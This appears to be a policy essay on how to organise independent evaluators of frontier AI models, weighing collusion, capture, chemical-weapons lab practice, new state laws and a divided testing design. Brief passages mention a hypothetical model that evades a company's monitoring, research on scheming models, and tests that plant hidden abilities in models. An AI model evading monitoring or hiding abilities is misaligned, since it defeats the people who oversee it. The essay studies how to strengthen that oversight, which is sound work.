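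Some critics suspect METR of exaggerating the risk of catastrophe because of its links to effective altruism, while the campaigners think evaluators play the risk down to stay on good terms with developers. Criticism from both sides doesn't prove that METR is neutral, because both could be partly right. METR could be too ready to look for certain kinds of catastrophe and too reluctant to criticise a company's decisions.

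The risks that evaluators don't test for are better evidence of a narrow outlook. Eric Syphard, who leads AI work at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models introduce vulnerabilities into software, or how much their answers vary from one prompt to the next. Booz Allen evaluates AI for its own clients, so he has a commercial reason to find fault with other evaluators. The gap he describes could still be real, and someone whose clients have to run the software is more likely to notice it than someone who studies whether AI will escape human control.

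Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would be another way to bring in evaluators with different interests. Rivals would have good reason to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them and to steal ideas. Curi reports that some people think the competition is too fierce for the plan to work. A milder version would give some places in a small circle to people from hospitals, electricity companies or banks, who would suffer the consequences of an attack and don't expect to work for an AI developer. Adding more organisations would change little if they all recruited from the same few laboratories.

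### When splitting the work makes collusion harder

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 1999) examines whether a government should divide a regulator's powers to protect it from the firms it oversees. In the model, a firm can offer regulators favours to hide what they learn. If one regulator learns everything, it knows what its silence is worth to the firm, and the two can easily strike a deal. If two regulators each learn a different fact, neither knows what the other has found, so each has to bargain without knowing how much its silence is worth. Some deals fail as a result, and the government can deter the rest more cheaply.

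In a hypothetical AI case, one evaluator finds that a model can break into a company's network, and another finds that it can avoid the company's monitoring. Either finding alone would require a small repair, but together they would delay a release worth $50 million. A single evaluator with both findings would know it could ask for a great deal, perhaps years of privileged access. Two separate evaluators would each know only that they had found a modest problem. If either asked for too much, the developer would refuse, and if it asked for little, it would have less reason to risk its reputation.

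Dividing the work also keeps the evaluators from seeing how dangerous the combination is. In the model, a government addresses this by receiving both reports and acting on them. OpenAI's programme divides the work among four assessors but has no equivalent outside body. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. Unless somebody outside OpenAI can read all four sets of findings together, the division may protect the company from a damaging overall picture more than it protects the public from collusion.

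The theory also assumes that the regulators bargain separately. Evaluators who share staff, funders and a host could come to agree on what is reasonable to overlook without discussing a particular case. Most AI developers can also choose their evaluators, which the firm in the model can't do with its regulators.

This last difference can make having more evaluators a disadvantage. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of giving in when a developer wants it to suppress a finding. The table compares two rules. Under the first, every evaluator examines the same risk and may publish, so the developer has to silence them all. Under the second, the developer needs only one evaluator who will give in, and can keep asking until it finds one.

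| Number of evaluators | Developer must silence them all, independent | Developer must silence them all, half the pressure shared | Developer needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 83% |

The middle column applies when half of each evaluator's chance of giving way comes from something that affects them all, such as fear of losing access to the same developer. Adding evaluators then soon stops helping, as with shared mistakes. None of the columns applies to evaluators who examine different risks, because if only one of them has seen a finding, the developer has to silence only that one.

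The last column shows the danger that Gujarat's regulator removed when it stopped letting factories choose their auditors. A government that wants to use several evaluators to protect against capture would have to make them examine the same things, let each publish its findings, and prevent the developer from choosing them.

### Who can afford to refuse

The usual argument for strong evaluators is that they can turn down bad terms. A developer can replace a small, little-known evaluator within a week and hardly anyone will ask why, but if it loses the best-known one, journalists and legislators will want an explanation. A single evaluator with a 5% chance of giving way would be more reliable than the five weaker ones in the table whose pressures are half shared, and much more reliable than five from which the developer could choose.

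METR's history gives this argument some support. Between its gpt-oss review in 2025 and its pilot with four developers in 2026, METR stopped needing developers' approval for its public reports. It presumably got better terms because developers valued its reputation, though growing public worry about AI may also have helped.

The November agreements suggest that a good reputation gives evaluators only limited bargaining power. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testing needed access equivalent to an employee's to be meaningful. Seven weeks later the company accepted access limited to agreed claims, models and periods. METR likewise accepted a smaller project than it had proposed. Perhaps both were right to accept, since a team inside OpenAI for four months will learn things that a team outside would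 not. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the company's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. If Apollo uses that right fully, the publicity may embarrass OpenAI into loosening the restrictions.

Established evaluators can decline to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. It may not have been rejecting Anthropic's terms, but its decision shows that an evaluator can take part in a test without giving the developer a favourable report to cite. A weaker company that needed the next contract might have provided a reassuring assessment.

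When a developer signs several evaluators at once, any one refusal also achieves less. If METR had walked away in November, OpenAI could still have announced three assessors. Mother Jones criticised the company for being able to dictate different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. Separate deals give a developer an advantage because an evaluator resisting a condition doesn't know whether a rival has already accepted it. Common minimum terms, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, could give smaller evaluators some of the bargaining power of a large one if enough of them refuse anything less.

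An evaluator strong enough to refuse a developer may become too strong for anyone else to correct. If governments rely on its verdicts and developers can't release models without its approval, whoever captures it controls the whole system. Its staff would face few consequences for a careless report, and developers that objected to an unfair verdict would have no other body to turn to. The evaluator therefore needs outside checks, such as a rival with access to the same models or a legislature that notices when its reports stop. Congress could notice that CAISI had stopped publishing only because the centre had published reports before.

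## Can some parts be consolidated and others kept separate?

A strong evaluator needs somebody able to correct it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the international ban on those weapons, arranges this while keeping central control. It guards the samples its inspectors collect, sets the standards for analysing them and picks the laboratories. But when a sample has to be analysed off-site, the OPCW always uses more than one laboratory.

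### How chemical weapons inspectors divide the work

OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, which describes practice around 2014, explains that inspectors split each sample into eight portions. The inspected country keeps one, the inspectors analyse two on site, and they hold the other five in case they need outside laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least two laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The OPCW's Director-General chooses them from an approved list. The laboratories must return any unused material, and OPCW staff compile the results, with details of each laboratory's equipment and methods.

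A country can reject proposed chemical weapons inspectors in advance, but once it has notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team. OpenAI, by contrast, often kept the right to approve individual members of the teams it had just agreed to let in. Chemical weapons inspectors may interview anyone who works at the site. The country's representatives sit in, so workers can't speak privately, but if the representatives refuse to let someone answer, the inspectors may record it.

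Any laboratory in a member country can apply to join the list. It must be accredited, have taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests. According to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, laboratories have 15 days in each test to identify any suspicious chemicals in six samples. One laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the answers. Laboratories on the list normally have to take a test every year, and the OPCW stops sending real samples to any that fail.

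The OPCW publishes the grades under each laboratory's name. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Four of the laboratories are suspended, presumably the four with a C or a D among their latest grades. All four had earned an A or a B in 2023, so a client who relied on those grades could have chosen a laboratory whose performance had since fallen. The list also includes Chinese, Iranian, Russian and American defence laboratories, which makes it hard for any one government to control the network.

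The laboratories are not fully independent. They help build a common database of known chemicals, which held data on about 5,000 compounds in 2014. They also exchange methods, as OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes. *Sampling and Analysis* warns that the database may lack the chemical a site is making, in which case two laboratories that rely on it could both miss that chemical. Outside experts check new entries, and investigators of alleged attacks look beyond the database, but the laboratories could still make the same mistake.

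The OPCW also keeps inspection reports confidential and doesn't disclose which laboratories worked on a case. This secrecy makes it harder for governments to pressure the laboratories, but it means the public usually can't tell whether two laboratories disagreed.

### What an AI version could copy

AI evaluators would find it easier to share a sample, because a developer can give any number of teams access to the same model, whereas a chemical sample eventually runs out. But the developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and lets evaluators query it, so they would need some assurance that they had all tested the same model and that the developer then released that one. A custodian could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights before the tests and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version.

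Disagreements between AI evaluators would be harder to interpret than disagreements between chemical laboratories. If two laboratories test portions of the same sample and only one finds a nerve agent, one of them has probably made a mistake. But if only one of two AI teams gets a model to plan an attack, both may have reported their results accurately, because they used different prompts and budgets.

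Proficiency tests look like the most useful part to copy, since AI evaluators have no recognised qualification. An organiser could train several models to have hidden abilities, mix them with ordinary models, and ask every evaluator to say which were which. The share of hidden abilities an evaluator found would estimate the detection rate needed for Kaur's calculation.

Such tests could also provide the first measurements of how correlated evaluators' errors are. Suppose two evaluators each miss 4 of 20 hidden abilities. If their errors are unrelated, they should both miss fewer than one ability on average (20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8). If they miss the same four, using both evaluators adds little to using one.

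A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one a model acquires in ordinary training. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want, and a test of evaluators would have the same problem. A poor score would be a good reason to keep an evaluator away from sensitive models, but a high score would not prove that the evaluator could find every real danger.

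The OPCW also helps new laboratories qualify. They can start with an easier competency test, and a twinning programme exchanges staff between paired laboratories. A similar programme could let less established AI evaluators learn from established ones before handling an unreleased model.

An AI evaluation body could not easily copy the OPCW's legal position. The Director-General can choose the laboratories because member countries agreed to this in a treaty, whereas most AI developers still decide for themselves whether to allow outside tests.

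### Who would choose the evaluators?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors under public oversight. The auditors could be businesses or nonprofits, and they would examine a company's security and internal decisions as well as its models. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would supervise them and could withdraw their accreditation. This nonprofit would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal, and the government would approve its standards.

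Brundage and colleagues don't want companies to grade their own work, but they also don't want to depend entirely on governments having enough expertise, capacity and agility. The troubles of the US government's testing centre in 2026 support the second worry. Several of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the evaluations. Their jobs give them an interest in the proposal, but also first-hand knowledge of what goes wrong.

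To stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, they suggest standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. These measures would help, but a developer that chooses its auditor can still favour a lenient one, as plants did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but these would solve only part of the problem, since even METR, which takes no payment, still needs an invitation from the developer.

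Where no single organisation has all the necessary skills, they would let several form a consortium. This eases the shortage of experts without requiring a merger. But a consortium that produces one joint report gives only one opinion, so it does not replace a second team.

They also define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and the two highest aren't yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. Until that level is feasible, adding auditors gives limited protection against a dishonest developer, which could show all of them the same misleading records.

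The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for several evaluators but would let a developer choose one specialist for each risk, much as OpenAI did in November. The freedom to report disagreements would then mean little, because a biologist and a cyber specialist will rarely have conflicting findings on the same risk. To ensure second opinions, the letter would have to ask for two evaluators on each major risk.

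The letter also asks that evaluators be free to report where they disagree with the company's own staff, which would work even with one evaluator per risk. Its other requests include unfiltered communication with the company's board, time limits on redactions, and funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report.

Random assignment would take the choice away from developers. Suppose a field has four approved teams, two of them lenient enough to clear a dangerous model. A developer that picks its own pair can always pick those two. If a regulator draws the pair at random, the chance of getting both lenient teams is one in six. If the developer may veto one team before the draw, the chance rises to one in three, and with two vetoes it can guarantee the lenient pair. The regulator would therefore have to judge each objection on its merits. The OPCW has a similar safeguard. Its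 Director-General can refer a country to the Executive Council if the country's objections leave too few inspectors.

Taking the choice away from developers doesn't settle who should set the danger line. An American executive order of June 2026 created a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models while the agencies keep the final decision.

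These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays them and would appoint them, so they would be less independent of the government, whose judgement they were supposed to check, than of developers.

### What the rules require

Three American state laws passed in 2026 set terms for outside auditors. They have different purposes, and none requires two bodies to test the same danger.

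| Law | Duty to use an outside body | Number and choice | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | None | No number set, developer chooses | Free of the developer's control. It may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
| California AB 1405 | None, but auditors must register from 2029 | No number set, developer chooses | No conflicting interests, and no auditing of one's own work |
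| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | One auditor, which the developer hires | No financial conflicts |

The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is more modest than the "landmark" its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, for example after lapses in cybersecurity. No developer has to hire one, but developers may want to, because an audit that follows an approved standard can count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if someone sues over harm from a model.

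SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplication by accepting reports that developers prepared for similar rules. This saves money when two rules require the same information. But if several authorities accept one report, a mistake in it misleads all of them, and a developer has less reason to pay for a second opinion.

AB 1405 controls who may sell audits rather than how many a developer needs. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors register by giving information about themselves and their methods, and they don't have to pass proficiency tests like the OPCW's. The law covers audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law, so many dangerous-capability tests may fall outside it.

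AB 1405 also bars auditors from assigning anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it, but the final version bars them only during the audit. Someone could therefore finish a favourable report and apply for a job at the company soon afterwards.

Of the two states, only Illinois makes developers hire an auditor. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*) and no financial conflicts (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But the auditor checks whether a developer follows the law and its own published safety framework, not how dangerous its models are. If a developer promises outside tests only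 "as appropriate" in its framework, an auditor might find it fully compliant even if it arranged none.

The public will see a redacted version of each Illinois audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the developer makes the redactions and that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. An OPCW laboratory, by contrast, reports to the body that chose it.

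The Illinois bill removed one possible obstacle to using several evaluators. Under an earlier text, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer could bring in a second team without triggering the duties that come with a release.

The European Union's code of practice asks for qualified, independent evaluators but doesn't say how many there should be or who should choose them. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't stop a developer from choosing its own evaluator.

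### One biological evaluation, divided

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model could help someone with an ordinary biology degree get past practical problems that people with that training usually can't solve. A public custodian holds a bank of hazardous problems and answers, but it doesn't run tests or judge results. Before anyone sees a score, the regulator decides that it would be alarming if a model could solve 40% of the problems.

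The regulator draws two teams at random from an approved pool of four. The teams share no staff or major funder. Each gets 20 business days with a version of the model that has no safeguards. Both run the same 40 problems from the custodian's bank, and each also runs 100 it wrote itself. They read and write hazardous material only on the custodian's premises, and neither sees the other's results before handing in its own.

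| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 common problems | 30% solved | 35% solved |
| The team's own 100 problems | 28% solved | 47% solved |
| Verdict | Not alarming | Alarming |

The teams' scores on the common problems are close enough that chance could explain the gap, so neither team seems much better at elicitation. Their disagreement probably comes from the problems each team wrote itself. Team B's may be too easy, or Team B may have thought of a way for a novice to succeed that Team A overlooked. If Team B had also done much better on the common problems, Team A would need to repeat its test with Team B's settings.

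The teams publish both verdicts, all four scores, their token budgets and a general explanation of why they disagree. The custodian keeps the problems and answers.

The alarm then delays the release for up to ten more business days. Team A reruns the problems the model solved for Team B. An expert from one of the two uninvolved teams reads the answers and judges whether they would work and whether the problems really stop novices. If Team B's successes hold up, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards before the release. If they don't, Team A's verdict stands. If the expert can't decide, the alarm stands, because an unnecessary safeguard does less harm than a missed danger. The losing team may publish a dissent.

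To compare this rule with simpler ones, we again assume that each team independently misses 20% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. We also assume that the recheck upholds 90% of correct alarms and 20% of false ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One team decides | 20% | 5% |
| Two teams, either alarm is final | 4% | 10% |
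| Two teams, both must raise the alarm | 36% | 0.3% |
| Two teams, a recheck settles conflicts | 7% | 2% |

The recheck does better than a single team on both measures, but its advantage shrinks if the teams make the same mistakes. If half of each team's misses had a common cause, the recheck would miss 13% of dangerous models instead of 7%. It would also do worse if the reviewing expert shared the teams' blind spots.

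### What the division costs

When the teams agree, the second team adds almost no time, because both work at once. Under these assumptions, they would disagree on 32% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and each disagreement could delay the developer by two weeks. A developer racing a competitor would resent the delay and might press the regulator to shorten the recheck.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example, each evaluator cost $6 million a year plus $500,000 for each model, so one team that tested ten models a year would cost $11 million. Two permanent teams, a custodian at $3 million and two rechecks at $200,000 each would cost $25.4 million. A pool of four would cost $37.4 million, because the regulator would have to keep two more teams ready.

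Random assignment therefore accounts for $12 million of the total. Sharing facilities or letting teams do other research between assignments could reduce this. If five developers each released two models a year and split the cost equally, each would pay about $7.5 million. That is 1.5% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois law's $500 million threshold for large developers, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

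Even with enough money, there may not be enough specialists to hire. With only the six virologists of the earlier example, the pool could have three teams, not four. The virologists could rotate among teams, but then the teams would share staff, and one person's mistaken idea could spread to all of them.

The division also exposes more material. If the custodian has a 2% chance of a leak each year, and each of the four visiting teams adds 0.5%, the total annual risk is about 4%. If all four teams instead kept their own copies and were only as secure as the custodian, the risk would be nearly 10%. Two teams, rather than one, have access to the unprotected model, for 20 days each.

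### Four arrangements compared

The comparison below assumes that, in the divided system, a regulator can require tests and assign teams. The other columns describe how each arrangement would probably work without unusual safeguards.

| | One body | Small circle | Open market | Divided system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Few copies, but one very attractive target | A few holders | Many holders, some with weak security | One holder, several groups of readers |
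| Expertise | Keeps scarce specialists together | Strong, but often one team per field | Uneven | Needs at least two full teams per field |
| Comparability | Good while methods stay the same | Limited, since evaluators cover different risks | Poor without common tasks | Good on common tasks only |
| Shopping | No rival to turn to | Possible where fields overlap | Easy | Very hard if assignment is random |
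| Shared error | No outside check | Likely where evaluators share tools | Depends on whether tests really differ | Lower, but common tasks and assumptions remain |
| Capture | One director or budget may be enough | Developers control access | Developers can replace strict evaluators | Requires influence over both teams, or over the regulator |
| Continuity | All testing stops | A whole field may stop | Others may take over if they have access | Another team can take over, but not from the custodian |

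Other arrangements do better than a divided system on some criteria. A single body protects scarce expertise better and costs much less. An open market could produce more varied tests than two assigned teams, especially if newcomers don't copy established teams. Without the power to assign teams, a divided system would become a small group of evaluators that costs more.

The custodian is the arrangement's weakest point for continuity. If an accident or an investigation closed the custodian's premises, neither team could run the common problems or reread its own hazardous ones. Keeping a sealed second copy elsewhere would solve this, but it would also give thieves a second target.

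The regulator is the part most vulnerable to capture, because it draws the teams by lot, sets the danger threshold and enforces the result. It could favour a developer by leaving a strict team out of the pool, and neither team that took part would know. Drawing the teams in public would stop the regulator from rigging the lottery, but it could still rig the pool. To prevent that, outsiders would need to see which teams applied, how they scored in proficiency tests, and why the regulator rejected any of them.
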